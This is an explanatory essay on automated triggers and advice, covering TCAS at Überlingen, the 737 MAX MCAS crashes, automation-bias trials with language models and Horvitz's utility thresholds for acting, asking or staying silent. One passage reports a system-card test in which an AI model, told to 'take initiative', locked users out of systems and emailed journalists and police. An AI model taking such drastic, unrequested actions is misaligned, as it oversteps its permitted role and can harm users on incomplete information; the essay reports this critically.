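The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on airliners gives scripted advice and leaves the flying to the crew. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until each one is closest. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an accident history from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the thresholds above 20,000 feet. At 48 seconds, a "traffic" alert prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, and at 35 seconds, a "resolution advisory" tells them to climb or descend, which they should do at once.

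*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS selects an instruction for the pilot. The software projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then issues the weakest instruction that gives enough separation. When both aircraft have TCAS, the first unit to choose a direction sends the other a message that rules out the same direction. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

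On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The only controller on duty in Zurich was moving between two workstations, and the visual conflict alert and the telephones were out of service. At 21:34:49 he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev crew did not follow the TCAS order.

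The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS "says 'climb'", and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, then said the other aircraft was at two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was coming from the left. TCAS then strengthened both orders, telling the Boeing's crew to descend faster and the Tupolev's to climb faster, although both aircraft were descending. They collided at 21:35:32, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

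TCAS had detected a real danger, and its orders, called resolution advisories, would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed them. The script wrongly assumed that both would. The Tupolev's flight manual treated air traffic control as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS maker's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, but also stressed that pilots should follow TCAS when the two disagreed. German investigators listed these partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes. Their report, quoted by FlightGlobal, says that under the system's philosophy, the only procedure after a resolution advisory is to follow it.

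That rule makes sense because the two TCAS units have already coordinated opposite directions, whereas a crew using its own judgement in the last 35 seconds does not know what the other crew has been told to do. The controller did not know about the advisories when he repeated his order. When the Boeing's crew reported theirs, 13 seconds before the collision, he was busy with another aircraft.

A script can also stop fitting as conditions change. Engineers built TCAS for the traffic of the 1990s, and it gave more and more needless alerts as traffic grew. Katz and colleagues explain that this was hard to fix because the logic consists of many interacting rules, and changing one can affect collision risk in ways that are difficult to predict.

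Its successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of penalties, which engineers calculate from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. A collision carries a large penalty, and an alert or a change of advice carries a small one. A simplified version of the system sometimes stays silent when another aircraft is approaching at almost the same height, since a short wait will show whether it will pass above or below. It also stays silent in the last moments if neither a climb nor a descent could prevent the collision.

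### MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing's remedy included the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor read above a threshold. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

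On Lion Air Flight 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but not fully at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in March 2019, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right one. All 157 people on board died.

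The aircraft had readings from two sensors that differed by 59 degrees, so at least one was wrong, but MCAS acted on only one of them. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the nine contributing factors that Indonesian investigators listed for the Lion Air crash included the reliance on a single sensor. An alert for disagreeing sensors was meant to be standard, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

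MCAS's repeated commands made a bad reading deadly. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position, so the movements could add up until the crew could not hold the nose up with the control column (FAA, 2020). A pilot's correction also reset the system, so MCAS, like the paperclip, responded to a refusal as if it were a new case.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a false MCAS activation and stop it. Its simulator tests moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not reproduce the broken sensor. In the real flights, the broken sensor also made the captain's control column shake, as if the aircraft were about to stall, and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB compared three flights with the fault and found that the crews responded differently from one another and did not match Boeing's assumptions. On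 the flight before the Lion Air crash, another crew in the same aircraft had cut off the electric trim and landed safely, so a crew could survive the fault, but only by diagnosing it amid several alarms.

The revised MCAS uses both sensors, acts once for each high-angle event, and stops before it takes away the pilots' control of the nose. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

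LeClair and colleagues take a lesson from the 737 MAX for automatic ground avoidance. It is not enough to show that a safety system prevents crashes, because the designers must also count the crashes it could cause. They use a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (unpreventable + unresolved + induced collisions) ÷ collisions without the system

An unresolved collision is one that the system tried and failed to prevent, and an induced collision is one that it caused. Suppose a fleet would have 100 crashes without the system. With it, the fleet has 20, of which 15 are outside what the system was designed for, 4 are unresolved and 1 is induced. The ratio of crashes with the system to crashes without it is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2, which is an 80% reduction.

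In this sum a failed rescue and an induced crash count equally, but LeClair and colleagues propose different limits for them. They would accept one failure to clear terrain per 1,000 flight hours, but in cruise only one false activation that creates a risk of collision per 100,000 hours. They reason that people the system fails to save were already in danger, while those it harms were not.

### Seven checks before switching a trigger on

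The same questions apply to everyday scripts. Suppose an online shop's software declares a parcel lost, ships a replacement and emails the customer if the parcel's tracking record has not changed for seven days.

| Check | Result for the lost-parcel rule |
|---|---|
| What else could set off the trigger? | A customs delay, a missed scan or a fault in the carrier's tracking data |
| Does the response suit nearly everyone who gets it? | No, because some customers have bought the item elsewhere and want their money back |
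| What does a false alarm cost, and can anyone undo it? | An extra item and its postage, which the shop will rarely recover |
| What independent reading would expose a bad input? | The number of parcels from the same carrier that stall on the same day |
| What happens if the trigger stays on after the response? | The replacement's record may stall too and set off another replacement |
| What must people do to make it safe, and have they done it in a realistic test? | Warehouse staff should spot duplicates, but nobody has tried this on a very busy day |
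| Which instruction wins if a person has already given a different one? | Nobody has decided, so a customer could get both a refund and a parcel |

On an ordinary day perhaps 30 parcels reach the seven-day limit, and the shop can absorb a few mistakes. If the carrier's data feed breaks down for a week, 5,000 might reach it in one night. The rule would then trigger 5,000 replacements based on one faulty source, much as MCAS acted on data from one sensor.

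A few changes would fix most of these problems. The software could stop and alert a manager once 100 parcels stall in a day, allow only one replacement per order, and check whether a support worker has already promised a refund. For expensive goods, it could also ask customers whether they want a replacement or their money back, so a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary email. For a $5 phone cable, shipping a replacement without asking is probably still sensible. The shop should repeat the checks when it changes carriers or starts selling abroad, since seven days without a tracking update mean something different for a parcel in customs.

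### When the script is a sentence

With a language-model agent, the shop could replace the rule with a standing instruction such as "if a delivery has gone wrong, put it right for the customer". The agent reads the instruction along with each message and judges whether it applies.

A language model can handle far more cases than a rule based on parcel tracking or a keyword search. A customer might write, "It came this morning. The party was yesterday." The tracking rule would do nothing because the parcel has arrived, and a search for words like "late" or "lost" would miss the complaint. A language model can easily infer that the parcel came too late and that sending a second one would not help.

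But the shop can no longer say exactly when the instruction will take effect. The version of ACAS X for airliners describes an encounter with five quantities, including the difference in height and the time left before a possible collision, so engineers can calculate its preferred action across their full range. They also test such systems on encounters generated from statistical models based on nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. The shop's instruction, however, has to work on any text a customer might send. The shop can test it on old messages, but these under-represent new products, new kinds of fraud and anything else customers have not yet written about.

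Anthropic documented a much more serious case in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model. Testers put the model in invented scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong. It had access to a command line, and its standing instructions included a phrase such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model often took drastic action, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information, and advised caution with such instructions.

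These were tests, not events at a real company, but they show that an instruction like "take initiative" doesn't specify when the agent should act. Someone who writes it may only want the agent to finish a spreadsheet without asking about every column, and may never have thought about fraud. A forged or misunderstood document could then mislead the agent as the faulty sensor did, and the agent couldn't take back an email that a journalist had already read.

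Asking the agent to check whether the situation fits is worth doing, but it is a weak safeguard by itself, since an agent that has misread a message may misread it again. Auto GCAS and the revised MCAS rely on comparisons and limits that are fixed in advance, and a shop can apply some of the same kinds of checks to a language model. The model could interpret the complaint while ordinary software limits refunds to $20, allows one per order and halts them all when the daily number jumps. The instruction should include examples of situations that fit and situations that don't, such as complaints that call only for an apology. Testers can then reword those examples, add irrelevant details or plant a false claim, and see whether the agent's decision changes when it should not.

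## How unrequested advice misleads people

People who didn't need the Microsoft Office paperclip's help with a letter knew it, so the offer did little more than annoy them. Wrong advice does more damage when people can't tell it is wrong. Horvitz's team saw this happen before they built the Lumière prototype.

### The false-confirmation loop

Horvitz and colleagues worked with psychologists from Microsoft's usability laboratory, who gave people of varying skill a set of tasks in Excel. They told these users that an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally guess how to help, showing its advice on a second monitor. The advice actually came from a human expert in another room, who watched a copy of the user's screen and typed suggestions. The experts did not know the tasks, so they had to infer each user's goal from mouse movements and typing, as software would.

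The experts could do this, but it was hard, and they were usually unsure both what the user's goal was and whether help would be worth giving. When an expert guessed wrong, users still read the advice carefully, even though they knew the system was experimental, and often tried the features it described. The expert took this as a sign that the guess was right and sent more advice on the same subject, which led the user further from the task.

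Any system that learns from what users do next is open to the same error, because its suggestion helps to cause the behaviour that it then counts as evidence. Suppose a program estimates a 30% chance that a user wants a chart. Without prompting, 90% of users who want a chart open the chart menu within a minute, and so do 5% of those who don't. If this user opens the menu, the probability rises to about 89%. But if the program has just recommended a chart, 60% of users who don't want one open the menu out of curiosity, while the figure for those who do stays at 90%. The same click should then raise the estimate only to about 39%. A program that ignores its own influence will still calculate 89%, and will keep recommending charts even to a user who wanted to sort a column.

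The damage spreads to other people if the program records each click as a success and uses it to choose their recommendations. Designers can limit this by withholding the suggestion from a random share of users and comparing what the two groups do. They can also measure something the suggestion doesn't directly cause, such as whether a suggested chart is still in the spreadsheet the next day.

### Pilots with a route already on the screen

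A suggestion can also change how people examine a problem they understand well. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave 30 airline pilots a program for rerouting flights in the air around bad weather. Ten pilots used each of its three versions, and all 30 worked through the same four cases.

In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route from point to point on a map and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. The on-request version could also find the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and rain. The automatic version did all this and also displayed its own route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

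In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had to get past thunderstorms scattered over a wide area. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have grown and merged. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version accepted this route, as did three of the ten with the on-request version. One of the ten sketchers drew the same route himself and chose it.

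With so few pilots, the difference between one and four means little, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time. The difference between three and four means even less. The experiment therefore gives no real evidence that an unrequested route misleads people more than a requested one. The recordings of the pilots thinking aloud are more informative, because they show how a finished plan affected what the pilots looked at.

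In the first case, pilots who sketched had to choose the route one leg at a time. Where the route turned past the storm, they zoomed in, saw how close the next leg came to it, and began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. Six of the ten chose a route that stayed further from the storm. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other versions looked at the computer's finished route on a map of the whole country and decided that it was fine. They were right in that case, but they had not considered the uncertainty that made the eastern route in the third case so poor.

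These pilots did consider alternatives to the computer's route. In the third case, nine of the ten with the automatic version explored more than one direction in detail, compared with five of the ten sketchers. Several worked out a western route but rejected it solely because they saw moderate turbulence in its last third. They then took the computer's route by default, without examining it as critically. One of them later said he would have preferred the western route.

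Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a shallow explanation. Alberdi (2009) similarly objects that the term encourages organisations to respond with training or new procedures even when those don't address the cause. If a pilot misses a danger because the display never gave him a reason to zoom in, telling him to trust the computer less won't necessarily make him look in the right place.

Pilots who planned by themselves sometimes chose poor routes too. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than going north. Three sketchers had not looked at the wind map. In the third case, one sketcher went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route would have. In the other three cases, every plan the pilots chose was at least acceptable, whichever version they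 used.

Smith (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on results from the 30 pilots and from 27 airline dispatchers who used the same three designs. Smith concluded that a computer's recommendation can change how people assess the situation if they see it early in their thinking. Designers often rely on a person to catch the computer's mistakes, but someone whose view of the weather comes from the computer is poorly placed to do so.

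### What an imperfect aid gains and loses

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the detailed results.

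Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred while they watched four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker, they had to press the correct button. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Of the 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could make mistakes, while the gauges and the map were always right.

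On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a quick look at the gauges or map would have shown that each was wrong. They still did better overall than students without the aid. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses, with some entries calculated by subtraction from Skitka's figures.

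| Events | Without the aid | With the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 71.9 | 83.0 | +11.2 |
| 6 that it did not announce | 5.8 | 3.6 | −2.3 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | about 6 | 2.1 | −3.9 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 | +5.0 |

People without the aid outperformed those who had it on the events where the aid failed, but not across all 100 events combined. The abstract of the 1999 article omits this distinction and reports only that people without the aid did better.

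Each failure of the aid did several times as much harm as each correct prompt did good. If these rates held for a less reliable aid whose failures were split evenly between silence and wrong instructions, that aid would stop being useful once it failed on about one event in five. This estimate is rough because people might become warier of an aid that failed so often. It also treats every mistake as equally serious, which is reasonable for mistakes about a gauge in a student experiment but not for an instruction to shut down a healthy engine.

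The students didn't follow the aid because they thought it was nearly perfect. They guessed that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and markers made more errors of both kinds. (The correlations were 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions.)

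### Wrong answers from language models

Warnings and training did not fully protect physicians either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

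Three reviewers, who didn't know which group each physician was in, scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 8.3 to 19.7). For the physician's first-choice diagnosis, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

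These averages cover all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among physicians who read a wrong recommendation. Consulting it was optional, so advice can evidently mislead people without interrupting them.

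The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so its 14-point difference combines the loss of correct advice with any harm from wrong advice. It doesn't establish that the flawed set was worse than no advice. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made accurate decisions far more likely, while incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below the professionals' baseline.

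Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Drops this large shouldn't be expected in an ordinary clinic, because the experiment was a harsh test, with a perfect start followed by errors in 30% of cases.

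Language-model advice may also mislead people with less training more often. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents in breast imaging, those with more training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The exact figure is unreliable because the sample was so small.

### When the advice is usually right

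In the trials above, researchers chose how often the advice would be wrong. When researchers don't alter the model's answers, doctors usually do better with the model than without it, though the size of the improvement varies widely.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians. Those who saw suggestions from GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those who worked without AI. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The paper also cites a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which access to a language model made no clear difference, and one by Everett and colleagues, in which two ways of combining doctors and AI scored 85% and 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. In both trials, the model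 alone also did better than doctors using it.

People err both by accepting wrong advice and by rejecting right advice. A hospital that worried only about automation bias could train its doctors to ignore a model that is right three times out of four. But the harm and the benefit fall on different patients. Advice that brings a 20-point gain on average can still harm a patient whose doctor had the right diagnosis and then changed it.

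### Asking the person to judge first

One possible defence is to withhold the advice until the person has answered. Bentegeac and colleagues had clinicians write down their diagnoses before seeing a fixed suggestion from GPT-5, then let them revise. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 seem to include cases where the suggestion was also right, so the risk to clinicians who saw a wrong one may have been higher.

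The clinicians also held on to wrong answers. In 178 responses, the clinician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but clinicians corrected only 85 of them. People who have already committed to a diagnosis may be more inclined to defend it, whether the advice against it is good or bad. However, the group with the extra step did not take measurably longer than the other group.

Expecting advice may also make people's first answers worse. Before they saw any suggestion, clinicians in the AI group were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI, even though the groups had similar backgrounds. Perhaps people put less effort into a first answer when they know help is coming. If so, answering first makes their judgment less independent than it seems. The trial also had no group that saw the advice before answering, so it can't show that answering first was what protected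 people from wrong suggestions.

Asking people to write down their own judgement before they see advice works better when they have minutes or days to decide and can make that judgement unaided. An airline crew with 35 seconds to avoid a collision can't write down an opinion before the collision-avoidance system gives its order.

### Changing what the advice looks like

With practice, the hidden experts in the Excel study learned to offer advice less often, break it into small steps, and use conditional wording such as "if you are trying to do x, then...". Horvitz and colleagues say that the experts improved over time but don't measure how much each change contributed.

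Conditional wording should keep advice from misleading people when the machine is unsure of the person's goal, because the person knows the goal and can check the condition at once. Someone who is trying to sort a column will stop reading at "if you want to make a chart". Conditional wording helps much less when the machine is unsure about the world. If it says "If this is appendicitis, operate", the doctor still has to work out whether the patient has appendicitis, which was the difficult question to begin with. The condition also makes the message slightly longer, and people still have to stop and read it.

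Telling people to check does little. In a second experiment with the same flight task, Skitka tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Neither this prompt nor a second crew member made a difference. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told in training that they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59. None of these measures reduced the number of events students missed when the aid did not announce them, which makes sense because there was no instruction to make them suspicious.

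Explanations can help, but their format matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its own errors, as a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The bare diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

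When the model's first answer was wrong, radiologists who saw its list of five diagnoses gave that answer in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only the diagnosis and about 30% for those who saw the step-by-step reasoning. This casts doubt on an idea from the flight-planning study. Layton and colleagues had hoped that if the computer offered the best route on each side of a storm, pilots would look at the weather to choose between them. They also warned that pilots might fixate on those routes and miss a better one. A list of diagnoses may have a similar effect because it gives the impression that someone has already considered the alternatives.

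The comparison between formats is not entirely fair, because GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in each format. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, but the top answer in its ranked list was right in 65%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. Part of its benefit may therefore come from more accurate answers rather than better checking by radiologists. The step-by-step format also gave radiologists about three times as much text to read as the bare diagnosis.

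### A machine that criticises the person's plan

Instead of proposing a plan, the computer could act as a critic, waiting for the person to make a plan and then pointing out problems. Layton and colleagues suggested a similar design, an alert that would warn pilots when a route ran too near a developing danger, but did not test it. Their results still give some idea of what a critic would gain and miss.

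A critic would have helped the sketchers who flew into headwinds without checking the wind map. The computer had the wind data, and if it had warned them that they would lose eight minutes, they would probably have chosen a northern route. A critic could also have told the pilot who went around all the storms that a western route would save a lot of fuel. Because these pilots would already have drawn a route leg by leg, they would also have examined the storms for themselves.

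But a critic misses whatever the program behind it misses. In the third case, a computer that treated the forecast as certain would have found nothing wrong with the eastern route. It would have had the advantage of not suggesting that route, but it would also have stayed silent if a pilot thought of it independently, as one did. The pilot could then have taken the silence as approval, much as Skitka's students missed events that their aid did not announce. A critic should therefore state what it has checked. "No storms on this route in the forecast; I have not considered forecast error" is more useful than a green tick. Critics also save less work than planners, because the person still has to find a good plan.

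When a machine produces the first plan, other models can criticise it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light signal for each recommendation. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

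Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the cues only together, but the traffic light seems more likely to have caused the improvement, since Skitka's students knew their aid was fallible and followed it anyway, while a red light shows a physician which case to recheck. Running three more models on every case costs money and takes time. The extra models help only when they don't share the first one's mistake, because if they all make it, the light is green for a wrong diagnosis.

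## Choosing between acting, asking and staying silent

Unrequested advice can mislead people as well as annoy them, so an agent needs a good reason to offer it. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a way to calculate whether it has one. The agent estimates the probability p that the user has a particular goal, uses p to calculate the expected utility of each option, and picks the option with the highest expected utility.

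### The threshold for acting

In the email assistant example, a colleague wants to talk on Thursday around three, and the user may want to set up a meeting. Acting, asking and staying silent each have one utility if the user has that goal and another if they don't. The numbers here are invented.

| Option | User wants a meeting | User doesn't want a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Act (send the invitation) | 1 | 0.2 |
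| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.8 |

Silence scores 0.4 when the user wants a meeting, rather than 0, because they can still set it up by hand.

To get an option's expected utility, the assistant weights its two utilities by their probabilities. Leaving asking aside for the moment:

expected utility of acting = 1 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

expected utility of silence = 0.4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

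These are equal when p is 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.57. Above this threshold probability acting is better, and below it silence is better. For any set of utilities:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the assistant acts on a goal the user doesn't have (a false alarm), the user loses 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If it stays silent about a goal they do have (a miss), they lose 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The threshold for acting rather than staying silent depends only on the ratio of these losses. It is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.9 if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

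The threshold should change with the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window is less of a nuisance on a large screen, which lowers the threshold. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because a rushed user loses more when the assistant fails to help.

### When a question is worth asking

Asking has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.05p. At p = 0.5 that is 0.825, compared with 0.7 for silence and 0.6 for acting. To maximize expected utility, the assistant stays silent when p is below about 0.31, asks when p is between 0.31 and 0.80, and acts when p is above 0.80. The old threshold of 0.57 no longer applies, because asking is better than either alternative at that point.

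A question is valuable because the answer can change what the assistant does. If users answer truthfully, the assistant always does the right thing, which scores 1 minus the bother of the question. In the table, that bother is 0.15 for someone who wants the meeting and 0.2 for someone who doesn't. When p is 0.57, the best the assistant can score without asking is about 0.66, so an answer adds about 0.34, well above the bother. When p is 0.9, acting already scores 0.92, so an answer would add only 0.08, which is less than the bother.

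Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models calculate it. The model lists the possible answers to a question, estimates how likely each one is and how it would change the best action, and asks only if the expected gain exceeds a set penalty for asking. In tests on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules in 18 of 20 conditions.

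Asking is less useful when the user can easily correct a mistake. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) accounted for possible corrections when calculating the value of a question, and found that asking first was often no better than acting and being corrected. In a household planning task without such corrections, their agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Language models simulated the users in these tests, so the results don't show how much real people mind being asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

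### A busy user and an action that can't be undone

Now suppose the user is concentrating hard on a report. The utility of an unwanted action drops from 0.2 to 0. The utility of asking drops to 0.7 if the user wants the meeting and 0.6 if they don't. The other utilities stay the same.

| The assistant | Relaxed user | Deeply focused user |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | p below 0.31 | p below 0.57 |
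| Asks | p from 0.31 to 0.80 | p from 0.57 to 0.67 |
| Acts | p above 0.80 | p above 0.67 |

Most people would expect the wider range for silence, but the lower threshold for acting is surprising. Horvitz says that a user's focus on another task should raise the threshold for acting, and it does, from 0.57 to about 0.63, when the assistant can only act or stay silent. When the assistant can also ask, the threshold falls because asking is worth less when the user is busy. At p = 0.7, the assistant would ask a relaxed user but would send the invitation without asking a busy one, even though it would be wrong three times in ten. If asking were worth 0.05 less in both cases, the assistant would never ask the busy user.

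That behaviour is reasonable if "acting" means opening a calendar, which the user can close again, but it is a bad way to decide whether to send an email. The score of 0 accounts for the user's annoyance but not for the inconvenience to everyone else invited.

One remedy is to penalize unwanted invitations more heavily. Utilities don't have to lie between 0 and 1, so the designers could score an unwanted invitation at −3, which raises the busy user's threshold for acting from 0.67 to 0.92, or at −10, which raises it to 0.97. But no finite penalty raises the threshold to 1, so an agent that is confident enough will still act, and an overconfident agent will act too often. For the most harmful actions, it is safer for people to write rules in advance that forbid the agent to act and let it choose only between asking and staying silent.

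### LookOut

Horvitz built the method into LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened a message, a classifier estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule something. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two kinds of message using a weighted sum of their text features. It learned the weights from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

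LookOut then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or acted. When it acted, it worked out the date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. Even then it produced only a draft, so a wrong guess did little harm.

If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited depended on p. In speech mode, it stayed longer if the microphone picked up a "hmmm". LookOut also had a manual mode, in which it acted only when the user clicked its icon. It could still put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have acted, so a cautious user could see how good its guesses were before letting it act on its own.

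The paper lists twelve principles for software of this kind, and LookOut illustrates nearly all of them.

| Principle | In LookOut |
|---|---|
| 1. Offer automation that clearly beats doing the task by hand | It finds the date and fills in the appointment |
| 2. Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals | The classifier gives a probability |
| 3. Consider the user's attention when timing help | It gives people longer to read a long message |
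| 4. Weigh costs, benefits and uncertainty before acting | It compares expected utilities |
| 5. Ask when a question would settle an important uncertainty | It asks when p is in the middle range |
| 6. Let people start or stop the service directly | They can click an icon, or say "go away" |
| 7. Keep wrong guesses cheap | It withdraws if the user ignores it |
| 8. Do less when less certain | It shows a whole week if the day is unclear |
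| 9. Let people refine the result | They can edit the appointment |
| 10. Behave politely | It apologises for a needless question |
| 11. Remember recent exchanges, so that people can refer to them | Horvitz gives no example |
| 12. Keep learning | It retrains on the user's own email |

### Doing less when unsure

Under the eighth principle, an agent has more choices than acting, asking or staying silent. If a message said "let's meet sometime next week", LookOut opened the calendar at the most suitable week and left the user to pick the day and time. Even if it chose the wrong week, the user was already in the calendar and probably close to the right week.

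A less intrusive option can replace many questions. Suppose the email assistant can also underline the date in the message, so that one click opens Thursday's calendar. For someone who wants a meeting, this is less helpful than a finished invitation, so its utility is 0.7. Someone who doesn't want a meeting will barely notice the underline, so its utility is 0.98. If the relaxed user's other utilities stay the same, underlining is the best option when p, the probability that the user wants a meeting, is between about 0.06 and 0.55. Asking is then worthwhile only between 0.55 and 0.80, half the previous range.

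A designer who can't decide where to set the thresholds may do better to look for another option that does almost no harm when it is the wrong choice.

### Where the utilities come from

Few people could assign a utility to an unwanted pop-up on a scale from 0 to 1. LookOut came with default utilities, which users could change. Users could instead set two thresholds directly, one for asking and one for acting. Horvitz notes that a threshold chosen this way still implies something about the utilities. For example, a user who wants the assistant to act only when it is at least 90% sure, and never to ask, is treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. Seeing that ratio might lead them to choose a different threshold. If users keep the defaults, LookOut relies on its designers' guesses about the utilities.

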